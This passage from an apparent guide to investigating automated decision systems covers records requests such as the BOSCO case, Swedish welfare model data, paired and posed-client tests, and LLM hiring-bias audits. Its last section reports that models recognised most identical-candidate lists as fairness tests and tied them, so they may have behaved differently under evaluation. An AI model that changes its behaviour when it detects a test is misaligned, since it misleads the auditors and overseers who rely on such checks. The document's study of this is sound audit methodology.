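Some state laws limit agencies' power to keep records secret by contract. Connecticut forbids public bodies to sign contracts that impair the public's right to see records. A New York court ruled that the state could not avoid its records law by promising to keep drug prices secret and leaving people to buy the price data from a private company. Reporters in such states have good grounds to object if an agency sends them a non-disclosure agreement, as five agencies did in Brauneis and Goodman's study.

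A vendor's claim is also much weaker for records that the agency created about its own decisions, such as Broward County's COMPAS scores.

### The source code of BOSCO

Trade secrecy is easiest to defend when a company wrote the software, but Spain's government claimed intellectual property in software of its own. It also cited a risk to public security, and the dispute lasted seven years.

A program called BOSCO decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a yes or a no, and the company has to follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons for a rejection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, more than half a million applicants were rejected. Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, found that some rejections were mistakes. It said that the program wrongly refused widows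 and required large families to give a consent that the regulations did not mention.

Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles complaints about refused requests, ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. The case files in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis that the ministry then handed over, which describes what the program is supposed to do. BOSCO's programmers had to translate regulations into computer instructions, and no one can fully check whether they did so correctly without the code.

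Two courts sided with the government, one in 2021 and the other in 2024. They relied on a report by a ministry IT official, who warned that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw unknown to the security staff and use it to access data on people's incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the report also warned that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre also advised that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any program objectively more severe.

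On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both decisions. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) addresses each of the government's grounds separately.

The court agreed that the state held copyright in BOSCO, which Civio conceded at the hearing. But copyright mainly exists so that creators can recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell it. The risk of the code being misused was not enough to justify a refusal.

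The court accepted the finding that disclosure adds some security risk, but noted that, by the Cryptologic Centre's own account, this is true of every program. If a general risk were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code from a public body, and the legislature had not written an exception that broad. Outside readers can also find flaws that the developers missed. Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

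The personal-data objection failed because the source code contains no applicants' data. The lower court had also cited exceptions for inspection work, economic policy and confidential decision-making, without explaining why any of them applied.

Civio (2025) called the ruling a giant step towards algorithmic transparency. It is a strong precedent for programs that grant or refuse social rights, but parts of it depend on the facts of this case. The court found that the government had described the danger of releasing the code too vaguely for it to outweigh the public interest. It did not find that release was safe, so an agency that can describe a specific danger might still win. The copyright reasoning would also be weaker for software that a company wrote and sells to other customers. The judges also gave weight to the lack of any independent authority that checks such programs, and one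 may be created later.

The court also suggested ways to limit misuse of the code, including a ban on sharing it and a duty of confidentiality, but its order doesn't impose any of them. Such conditions would let Civio look for errors but stop others from repeating the check.

For a machine-learning system, a ruling like this would also have to cover the model file, which Rotterdam at first withheld.

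### Winning and still waiting

Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, and it listed getting the ruling enforced among its aims for 2026. More than seven years after the request, it had obtained mainly the documentation that the Transparency Council ordered released in 2019.

Delay isn't a legal ground for refusal, but it can keep records from requesters just as effectively. Even requesters who win a ruling may not get the records. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. The central government was responsible for 324 and regional and local bodies for 942. The count leaves out rulings that officials followed, so it doesn't give a rate of disobedience.

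Cost can also be an obstacle to getting records. The National Court ordered Civio to pay the costs of its failed appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court later cancelled that order and made each side pay its own costs, but Civio couldn't have known that when it decided to continue. A small newsroom that goes to court takes the same financial risk. Fees can end a request much earlier, as when agencies asked Brauneis and Goodman for large sums.

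Slow disclosure can also ruin the audit. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year, so a reporter who requests "the model" and waits seven years could receive one that scored nobody in the period under investigation. Reporters can reduce this risk by requesting the version in use on a particular date and asking the agency to preserve it while the appeal continues.

### Private data and records that nobody kept

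Privacy is the most sympathetic reason to refuse. A file of benefit investigations may record illness, income and family breakdown, and removing the names doesn't always hide who the people are. An audit for bias needs data on the most sensitive traits, such as ethnic origin or disability.

The human-rights group Amnesty International investigated the fraud-detection algorithms of Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, from 2022 to 2024. In an account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Amnesty says the agency released redacted documents about the design of some algorithms but refused full access to the code and data on the grounds that they were too sensitive. The agency also turned down a joint audit.

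Amnesty then asked for demographic statistics and outcomes for the people the algorithms had assessed. Statistics like these needn't identify anyone, so privacy is a much weaker objection to releasing them. The agency replied that it held no demographic data and that it consistently overwrote its record of which cases were high-risk, leaving no history of the flags.

An appeal can't do much about that answer, because records laws generally cover existing documents and don't oblige an agency to collect new data. If the Danish reply is accurate, the agency itself could not have checked whether its algorithms flagged some groups more often over time. A reporter can make that the story. She can also request the current flags at regular intervals to build up a history, though an agency that refuses one such request will probably refuse them all. Another public body may also have a copy of the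 data.

Amnesty still learned from the documents about Really Single, a Danish algorithm that is meant to predict whether people who claim benefits as single really are. According to the documentation, its inputs covered unusual living arrangements, and inputs about housing weighed heavily in the prediction. Amnesty argued that this could single out migrant families, who more often live with several generations in one home. But without data on outcomes, it couldn't show how often the algorithm discriminated.

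### When disclosure would help people cheat

Udbetaling Danmark, Rotterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also argued that disclosing a model would let people cheat it. That is a reasonable concern in some cases. In the reporters' copy of Kenya's health-insurance formula, owning a phone raised a household's predicted income. A family that knew this could leave the phone off the form, and officials would have trouble checking.

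Disclosing which inputs a model uses helps people cheat only if they can change an input, or lie about it, without getting caught or losing more than they gain. Disclosing that a model uses age doesn't help them, because they can't change their age and the agency already knows their date of birth.

| Information | Could a claimant use it to cheat? |
|---|---|
| Age, sex or country of birth is an input | No, the claimant can't change it and the agency can usually check it |
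| Ownership of a phone is an input | Yes, if nobody checks the answer |
| Registered address and household members are inputs | Sometimes, though a false registration carries its own risks |
| Exact weights and the cut-off score | Yes, if enough of the inputs are ones the claimant can change |
| Error rates by sex or origin | No, they don't tell anyone what to change |

Organised fraud is a harder case. A gang that files claims under stolen identities can choose ones that the model rates as low risk, so even the weights on fixed traits would be of some use to it. This is a fair reason to keep a working model's exact weights from the general public, but a poor one for withholding a retired model or refusing access to an auditor who has agreed to keep the weights secret.

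Agencies sometimes also worry that people will cheat more if they learn how few cases anyone checks. That might justify withholding the number of investigations, but not information about whether women are investigated more often than men.

### Three years of refusals in Sweden

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws and regularly tops transparency rankings. Lighthouse Reports sent requests about welfare algorithms in nine countries, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was by far the least open.

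Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes reporters' attempts to get records from a Swedish agency that uses machine learning to choose which benefit applications to investigate. The reporters, working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, sent their first request in October 2021, and the agency rejected it. Over the next three years, they sent dozens of requests and hundreds of emails and went to court twice, but the agency refused nearly everything. It would not say whether it had trained its models on random samples, or how many people a model had flagged, on the grounds that fraudsters might use the information.

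As a test, the reporters eventually requested figures that the agency had already published in its own annual reports, and the agency told them the figures were confidential. Anyone planning a fraud could have looked them up, so the gaming argument was plainly wrong in this case. The refusal also suggests that officials were applying the argument to the whole subject without considering what each document would reveal. In another exchange, a senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!" about one of the reporters, apparently forgetting that the reporter was copied in.

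A separate supervisory body, ISF, had examined one of the agency's models in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected that conclusion. Lighthouse asked ISF for the data behind its report, and ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to release.

The data cover temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. They record 6,129 investigations from 2017 and whether each found a mistake in the application. The model picked 5,082 of the cases, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random.

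ISF's release also handled the privacy problem sensibly. It contained no names and came as five separate versions, each broken down by a single trait: sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. (Statistics Sweden counts people as having a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.) Nobody could link the versions to build a profile of one person, but this also meant Lighthouse could not examine groups defined by more than one trait, such as women with a foreign background.

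### Why the 1,047 random cases matter

The reporters could calculate precision from the cases that the model picked. They also needed the random cases to calculate the two error rates, because those cases show how often applicants in general make mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports used them to estimate the whole table of right and wrong predictions for the 977,730 people who applied that year. The calculation for men went like this:

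1. Men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample, so about 429,600 of the applicants were men.
2. The share of men in the random sample who had made a mistake gives an estimate of how many of those 429,600 had made one.
3. The investigations show how many men the model flagged correctly and how many it flagged wrongly.
4. Subtracting the correct flags from the estimated number of men with mistakes leaves the men whom the model missed.

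Repeating the same steps for women lets the reporters compare false positive and false negative rates. With only 1,047 people in the sample, estimates such as the 43.94 percent figure could easily be off by three percentage points. The reporters therefore redrew the data at random 10,000 times to check that the differences between groups were unlikely to be due to chance.

The sample is also useful without a model. In the random cases, women made mistakes no more often than men, so the agency couldn't say that worse applications explained why the model picked women more than 1.5 times as often as men.

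### Results that point in different directions

The table gives the results as ratios. A value of 2 means the rate for the group named first is twice the rate for the other group.

| Groups compared | Share flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
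| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

All four groups named first did worse on the first two measures. The model also missed more of the mistakes made by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and people with higher incomes. But precision was higher for three of the four groups named first. For example, investigators were more likely to find a mistake when the model flagged someone with a foreign background than when it flagged someone with a Swedish background. COMPAS also had higher precision and more false positives for Black defendants.

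The reporters also used a measure called equal burden, under which a group's share of the investigations should match its share of the mistakes. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 300 people in group A and 200 in group B make a mistake. If the model flags 25 people in A and 10 in B for investigation, group A makes 60 percent of the mistakes but gets 71 percent of the investigations. According to Lighthouse's analysis, the Swedish model put an unfair burden on all four groups named first in the table.

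The finding about women is the strongest, because the measures agree. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model flagged them more often, and its flags were less often right. The finding about foreign background depends on which measure is chosen. An agency that cared only about precision could take the higher precision for people with a foreign background as a reason to investigate even more of them. Most people would want it to consider something besides precision before doing so.

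The model flagged about 0.5 percent of applicants, so an honest applicant's chance of a wrongful flag was well under 1 percent on average. "Three times as likely" therefore compares two small risks. The low average risk does not reduce the harm to a parent whose payment stops during an investigation.

The data have other limits. They are from 2017, and the agency refused to supply newer figures. The 2017 data also don't separate honest mistakes from fraud. Because the agency disclosed neither the code nor the inputs, nobody outside the agency can say why the model picked more women.

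### The agency's defence

The Social Insurance Agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being selected for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But benefit payments can be delayed during an investigation. The agency also created a procedure for checking that its models treat groups equally and, when asked why, said this was "appropriate". It is odd to have such a procedure if selection does no harm.

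Lighthouse obtained a description of the procedure through a records request and applied it to the 2017 data. The agency first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. The group fails if its share doubles or halves between the two, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of the flagged people with its share of the correct flags. The group fails this second test if the two shares differ by more than 10 points. A unit in the legal department then decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

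The 2017 model would have passed, because only the share of people with higher education had halved, and that group passed the second check. The limits are very loose. Men were about 44 percent of the random sample, so their share could drop to 22 percent before the model failed, and it would then be picking about seven women for every two men. The invented example would also pass. Group A's share rises from 50 to 71 percent, which is within the limit, so the agency would never reach the second check.

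The reporters also examined the fraud that the secrecy was supposed to prevent. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in temporary parental benefit and that parents took 800 million of this on purpose. It based the estimate on a random check in which 20.2 percent of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without caseworkers establishing intent. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met this threshold. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been just over 6 percent.

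The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, again saying that this would help fraudsters. But the limit was already known, and it's hard to see how knowing the reason for it could help anyone cheat. Criminal cases show that the agency had much less evidence of deliberate cheating than its estimate implied. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 suspected cases and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 ended in convictions and 83 in plea bargains. Courts need more proof than an estimate does, so these figures don't show that the other parents were honest.

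When asked whether the agency should be more transparent, Anders Viseth, who oversees the fraud algorithm, said, "I don't think we need to be."

### A leaked test of age estimation

The Swedish reporters found a second public body that held the same data. When no other body holds the data, a leak may be the only way to get it.

Britain's Home Office plans to use facial age estimation, software that guesses a person's age from a photograph, on asylum seekers who say they are children. A child whom officials wrongly treat as an adult can end up in detention or sharing a bedroom with adult strangers. Sources told Lighthouse Reports that the Home Office had tested the software internally. Lighthouse Reports requested the evaluation, but the Home Office refused, saying that officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue without outside interference.

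Officials who expect to see every draft in a newspaper may indeed stop writing down their doubts. But test results are not advice, and American courts have made this distinction for algorithms. The US Freedom of Information Act protects deliberations that come before a decision, and Bloch-Wehba found no case in which a court had extended this protection to an automated decision system. When the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, tried to use a similar state exemption to withhold its methods for valuing homes, the court ruled that the records were factual. American rulings don't bind the Home Office, but the distinction would also make sense in Britain, where a department could black out its recommendations and release the error rates.

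Lighthouse then obtained a leaked copy and published its findings with WIRED and The Independent in June 2026. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* summarizes the evaluation, which was dated April 2025 and covered seven algorithms and 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Even the best-performing algorithm tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and on average it put 17-year-olds at 18 or over. Its average error for men from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. An error of that size could lead the software to class a 14-year-old as an adult, though the average doesn't show how many girls it would have classed that way.

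A leaked report has weaknesses that a released dataset wouldn't have. The reporters had the department's summary but not the photographs, so they couldn't rerun the tests. They also couldn't tell whether the best performer was Cognitec, the German company that won the contract in May 2026. Leaks depend on someone being willing to take a risk, so other newsrooms can't repeat the method at will.

The reporters partly made up for this with public data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software and publishes charts of the results, including for a version that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind the charts from the web page's code. NIST reports what share of 16-year-olds the software places at or above each age, so the reporters could work out the full spread of guesses by subtraction. For example, if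 the software places 70 percent at 17 or over and 60 percent at 18 or over, it places 10 percent at 17.

Cognitec's software classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in webcam photographs taken by US border officers, and more than a third in better photographs from immigration interviews. Across all the datasets, it classed more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of those from eastern Europe. Photographs taken at the British border may be closer in quality to the webcam pictures, since the leaked report describes photographs from first encounters as "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people.

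The usual remedy is to set the cut-off above 18, so that the software treats people as adults only if it estimates their age at, say, 24 or more. Fewer children are then classed as adults, but more adults are classed as children. Raising the cut-off also widens the relative gap in errors between groups, as it did with COMPAS. With the cut-off at 18, the software was more than twice as likely to mistake a 16-year-old for an adult if they were West African than if they were eastern European. At 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

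Cognitec replied that all the algorithms NIST tests have such biases and that its own biases are low compared with those of similarly accurate software. The Home Office said that the software would assist officers without overruling them, that officers would treat anyone whose age was uncertain as a child, and that the National Physical Laboratory would review the trials.

EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* cites Home Office figures showing that, in the second half of 2025, officials first assessed as adults at least 326 people who later turned out to be children. NIST's tests don't include assessments by officials, so they can't show whether the software would have done better or worse with those 326 people.

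## Posing as a customer or advertiser

Open-records laws rarely apply to private companies, but a company that sells to the public has to deal with any customer, so a reporter can buy an advertisement, fill an online shopping cart or submit a résumé. These posed-client tests can show that a safeguard failed, that customers see different prices, or that a trait such as race changed a result. The effect of a trait is the hardest of these to establish and usually requires a paired test.

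### How a paired test works

1. Choose one trait, such as sex, and decide how the application will signal it, for example through the first name.
2. Write two applications that match in everything else.
3. Decide at random which of the two goes first.
4. Record both results, then repeat with new pairs.
5. Count the pairs in which the results differed, and which side each one favoured.

The order of the two applications has to be random because software may treat the first differently from the second. If the woman's application always goes first, journalists can't separate the effect of her sex from the effect of applying first.

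Journalists need to repeat their tests because many systems give different results for the same input. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on two live recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and sent one of ten candidates with identical CVs to each listing. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. A reporter who had sent Talenteria one application from a man and one from a woman could have found a large gap unrelated to sex. Running a few identical pairs first, as Privacy International did, shows how much the results vary by chance.

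### Counting the unequal pairs

Suppose a reporter poses as two applicants, A and B, and sends 100 pairs of enquiries to a rental website that screens tenants automatically. The website gives A and B the same answer in 72 pairs, accepts only A in 20, and accepts only B in 8.

The ties don't reveal which way the website leans, so the calculation uses only the 28 unequal pairs. If the trait made no difference, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then typically be about the square root of 28:

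z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 12 / 5.29 = 2.27

This is McNemar's test. By convention, a z above 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a z of 2.27 or more in either direction about 2 percent of the time. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly, which is safer with so few pairs, gives just under 4 percent.

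The result is fairly good evidence that the website favours A, but the strength of that preference is uncertain. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The reporter also can't tell any particular B that they lost the flat because of the trait. Eight pairs favoured B, so chance probably produced some of the 20 that favoured A. The many ties don't prove that the website is fair, because if it rejects nearly everybody, nearly every pair will tie whether or not it is biased against B.

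Social scientists often use unpaired tests instead, sending each employer or landlord only one application and comparing overall averages. According to Vecchione and colleagues, these tests can be more efficient and arouse less suspicion, but they can't identify which employers discriminate. Critics call the result "villainy without villains". Algorithm audits mostly avoid this problem because every application goes to the same system.

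### Housing ads that Facebook had promised to stop

In 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at people looking for a home. Its reporters used Facebook's targeting menu to hide the ad from anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. The federal Fair Housing Act prohibits housing ads that show a preference by race, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. Facebook said it would build an automated system to catch illegal ads, and in February 2017 announced that the system was ready.

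Later that year, ProPublica checked by inventing a New York apartment and advertising it with the same settings as in 2016. Its reporters bought dozens of ads in all, excluding groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps, and Facebook approved every one. An ad that excluded people interested in Islam took 22 minutes to approve, and none of the others took more than three. One of the approved ads excluded nobody by name but targeted the Brooklyn postal codes where most residents were white, which made the postal code a proxy variable for race.

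This was a good test because Facebook had said in advance that its system would reject ads that excluded racial categories and ask the other advertisers to certify that they were obeying the law. The reporters got no rejections and never saw a certification screen. The finding doesn't need statistics, since a single approved ad proves that the safeguard can fail.

One approved ad doesn't show how often the system fails, and even dozens give a poor estimate. Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said that the system had flagged millions of other ads, and both statements could be true. One newsroom bought all the test ads within about a week, so a single fault could have let them all through. Suppose ProPublica had bought exactly 40 ads and the system had an independent 10 percent chance of catching each. All 40 would get through only about 1.5 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 40).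 With a shared fault, however, all 40 could get through even if the system usually caught many such ads. To estimate a failure rate, the reporters would have needed to spread their purchases over months and over different advertisers.

ProPublica also deleted each ad as soon as Facebook approved it. That was responsible, but it meant the test couldn't show who would have seen the ads. The test also couldn't show how many real landlords used these settings.

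### The same groceries at five prices

Prices change often, so prices from different days prove very little. In September 2025, the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union to compare prices at the same moment on Instacart, a platform for ordering groceries from local shops.

Volunteers joined an hour-long video call, entered the address of a particular store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. They set the order for collection, or for delivery to the store's own address, so that delivery wouldn't affect the prices. Then they took screenshots and stopped before paying. The researchers ran five of these tests, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In one test, all the participants sat in the same conference room, so their location couldn't explain the price differences. In total,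 437 people took part, and 193 of their submissions were usable.

Shoppers saw different prices for 74 percent of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals also differed, and in Seattle the same groceries came to $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others.

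The researchers also found misleading discounts. Instacart showed everyone the same $3.99 price for crackers at a Seattle Safeway, but it listed the original price as $5.93 for some and $6.69 for others.

This evidence is strong because the test needs no assumptions about the shoppers. If two people see different prices for the same box of cereal in the same store at the same time, the prices vary. The researchers found similar variation at four other chains in a smaller check with 88 volunteers.

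The researchers' estimate that the practice could cost a household $1,200 a year is much weaker. They took Instacart's figure for what a family of four spends on groceries in a year, $17,424, and multiplied it by 7 percent, the average variation between baskets. Judging by the totals they published, 7 percent is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets at a store. A family would lose $1,200 only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise always have got the cheapest. Each test lasted an hour, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone keeps getting the highest prices for a year.

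### Who got the higher prices

The researchers also compared average prices by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart, then ran regressions that considered several of these together. Any differences were small and could easily have been due to chance. The analysis of shopping history left out the Safeway tests because the researchers hadn't collected that information in them.

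Finding no link means little unless the test was big enough to detect one. For a comparison of two groups of n people each, the smallest difference in averages that a test will detect 80 percent of the time is approximately:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / n)

The difference d is measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of one shopper's total from the average. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of success, called power. With 20 people in each group, d is (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.316, or about 0.9.

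The 193 submissions across five tests leave about 39 people per store, so groups of 20 women and 20 men are realistic. Suppose basket totals at one store have a standard deviation of $3. The comparison would be likely to detect a difference only if women's totals averaged at least about $2.70 more than men's. It would miss a true difference of $1.20 about three times in four.

Pooling the stores makes smaller differences detectable. Comparing two equal halves of the whole sample could reveal a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but a minority of 20 people would still be hard to compare with everyone else. The test makes a large surcharge for one sex unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small surcharge or one that affected only a small group.

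### What Instacart said

Instacart told the researchers that its price tests assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It also said that only ten retailers took part and that "most customers see the standard price". The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company denied this was surveillance pricing, in which a seller sets prices using a customer's income, shopping history or other personal information.

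The volunteers' data are consistent with random assignment but don't prove it, because of the sample size issues described above. In *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, describe using customers' age, income and purchase history. Instacart answered that the patents use broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows what a company has considered doing, so it's a reason for further tests but poor evidence of what happened in September 2025.

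Gardner and Gedye also contrast Instacart's remark about the standard price with a finding that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Nobody in the tests actually paid, and the full study gives the 92 percent figure only for the Seattle store. At the Target in Saint Paul, about a quarter of the shoppers saw the lowest total. The remark and the finding also don't conflict. In Seattle, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, which was both the most common price and the highest. If that was the standard price, most shoppers saw it and the rest saw a lower one.

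The claim about retailers held up less well. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing different amounts for that charge.

The volunteers' screenshots showed that prices varied, and an email helped to show that this was intentional. Fortune's *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI* (2025) reports that Costco accidentally sent Consumer Reports the email, which was between Costco and Instacart and called the practice "smart rounding".

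### When two minutes matter

For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, Consumer Reports used a similar method and had 174 volunteers check fares on Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026. All 30 routes in the online test produced at least two clusters of prices, according to the Miami Herald's *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides*, and the largest gap was 163 percent. The median gap between the highest and lowest clusters was about 50 percent.

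These gaps are far larger than Instacart's, but harder to interpret. The testers treated rides as the same if they had the same start and end and were priced at almost the same time. Uber told Consumer Reports that these were not the same trip. According to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Same rides, different prices*, Lyft said that two minutes can make a big difference to a fare. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but their objection is reasonable, because a taxi app may well raise its fares when a concert ends, whereas a supermarket is unlikely to reprice its eggs for that reason.

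Some of the volunteers' requests fell within the same minute, and those deserve the most weight. In a stronger design, two phones would take turns requesting the same ride, perhaps ten times each. Timing may fully explain the differences if fares vary about as much on each phone as they do between phones, but it is a poor explanation if one phone consistently shows higher fares.

### Bloomberg's thousand rankings

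A tester can give invented job applicants any trait, which wasn't possible with the real people in the grocery and taxi tests. In March 2024 Bloomberg published a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. Some companies had begun to build these models into recruiting tools.

The reporters made 800 names, 100 each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women. They wrote eight nearly identical résumés for each of four real jobs, gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank them. They repeated this 1,000 times. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the project, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, names typical of Asian women came first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as names typical of Black men. Which groups ranked higher depended on the job, and for a human-resources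 role GPT tended to rank women's names higher.

FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that GPT-3.5 would fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination. A common American benchmark, the four-fifths rule, raises a warning when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the best group's. The rule doesn't account for chance. With eight equally good candidates, one from each group, each group should come first about 125 times in 1,000 rankings, but an unbiased ranker would often put one group first 112 times and another 138 times.

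In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner tested the results for statistical significance. GPT-3.5's results differed from chance for the financial analyst and human-resources jobs but not for the software engineer and retail manager jobs. GPT-4's results didn't clearly differ from chance for any of them. Lerner runs a hiring platform, so she has a commercial interest in how people judge recruiting software. Her claim that Bloomberg's data contained "no evidence of racial bias" contradicts her own results for GPT-3.5, two of which were far too uneven to be chance.

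The figures for software engineers are also inconsistent. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first 11 percent of the time, 36 percent less often than the best-placed group. That group must then have come first about 17 percent of the time, a share that an unbiased ranker would rarely produce over 1,000 rankings. But Lerner calculated that chance could easily explain GPT-3.5's results for that job, with a p-value of 0.47. The two results can't both come from the same 1,000 rankings. The safest conclusion is that GPT-3.5 showed name bias for at least two jobs, and that the evidence of bias in GPT-4 was weak.

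### The bias in newer models

Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones behave differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time, and answered yes or no to a phone interview.

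GPT-3.5 accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The formula from the rental example gives:

z = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) = 510 / 37.4 = 13.6

Chance can't plausibly explain that result, although the model treated both candidates alike in 94 percent of the pairs. The overall gap was 2.1 percentage points. Human recruiters had favoured white names by 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large American companies.

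None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap.

| Model | Released | Race gap in acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
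| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men, and ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

The four pairs for each job posting aren't independent, because a model's responses may depend on the posting itself. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings, and their results still held. Two of the nine gaps in favour of Black names are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once.

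The researchers suggest that developers' fairness training first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. A preference for Black names is still unequal treatment, so an employer who dropped a biased model in 2023 and bought a newer one might then have treated a different group of applicants unfairly.

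### When the model recognises the test

Bloomberg asked for a ranking and Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, which might explain part of the difference between their results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, directly compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They sent 40,726 requests about invented job applications, loan applications and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

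The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so they applied a correction, after which none remained significant. A small advantage for Black names in job ratings came closest. Unlike many audits, the study reports how small an effect it could have detected. For job rankings, it ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. For loans and emergency patients, it could rule out only larger effects.

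The obvious form of paired test did not work for rankings. When the researchers listed four applications that differed only in names suggesting different races, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89 percent of these lists as tests of fairness or bias. It isn't clear whether they tied the candidates because they had detected a test or because the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, the ties don't show how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

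The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications in each list. Across the lists, every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position in the list. When asked an open question, the models described only 2 percent of the lists as fairness tests. The comparison is still matched, but across many lists instead of within one pair.

Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings. A tester who always listed the candidate with the white-sounding name first could have mistaken this effect for racism.

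Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side test of different wordings, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale than those with white names. But the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

### What a name leaves out

*AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, warns that the names used in audits also suggest social class, and that names coded as Hispanic don't isolate race. A gap in results between Emily and Lakisha might therefore partly reflect class. Employers can also remove names but leave other clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (March 2026) used anonymised résumés with sociocultural markers and found that 18 models ranked eight groups in a moderately to strongly similar order. A model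 that passes a test using names might still fail one that uses hobbies, languages or clubs.

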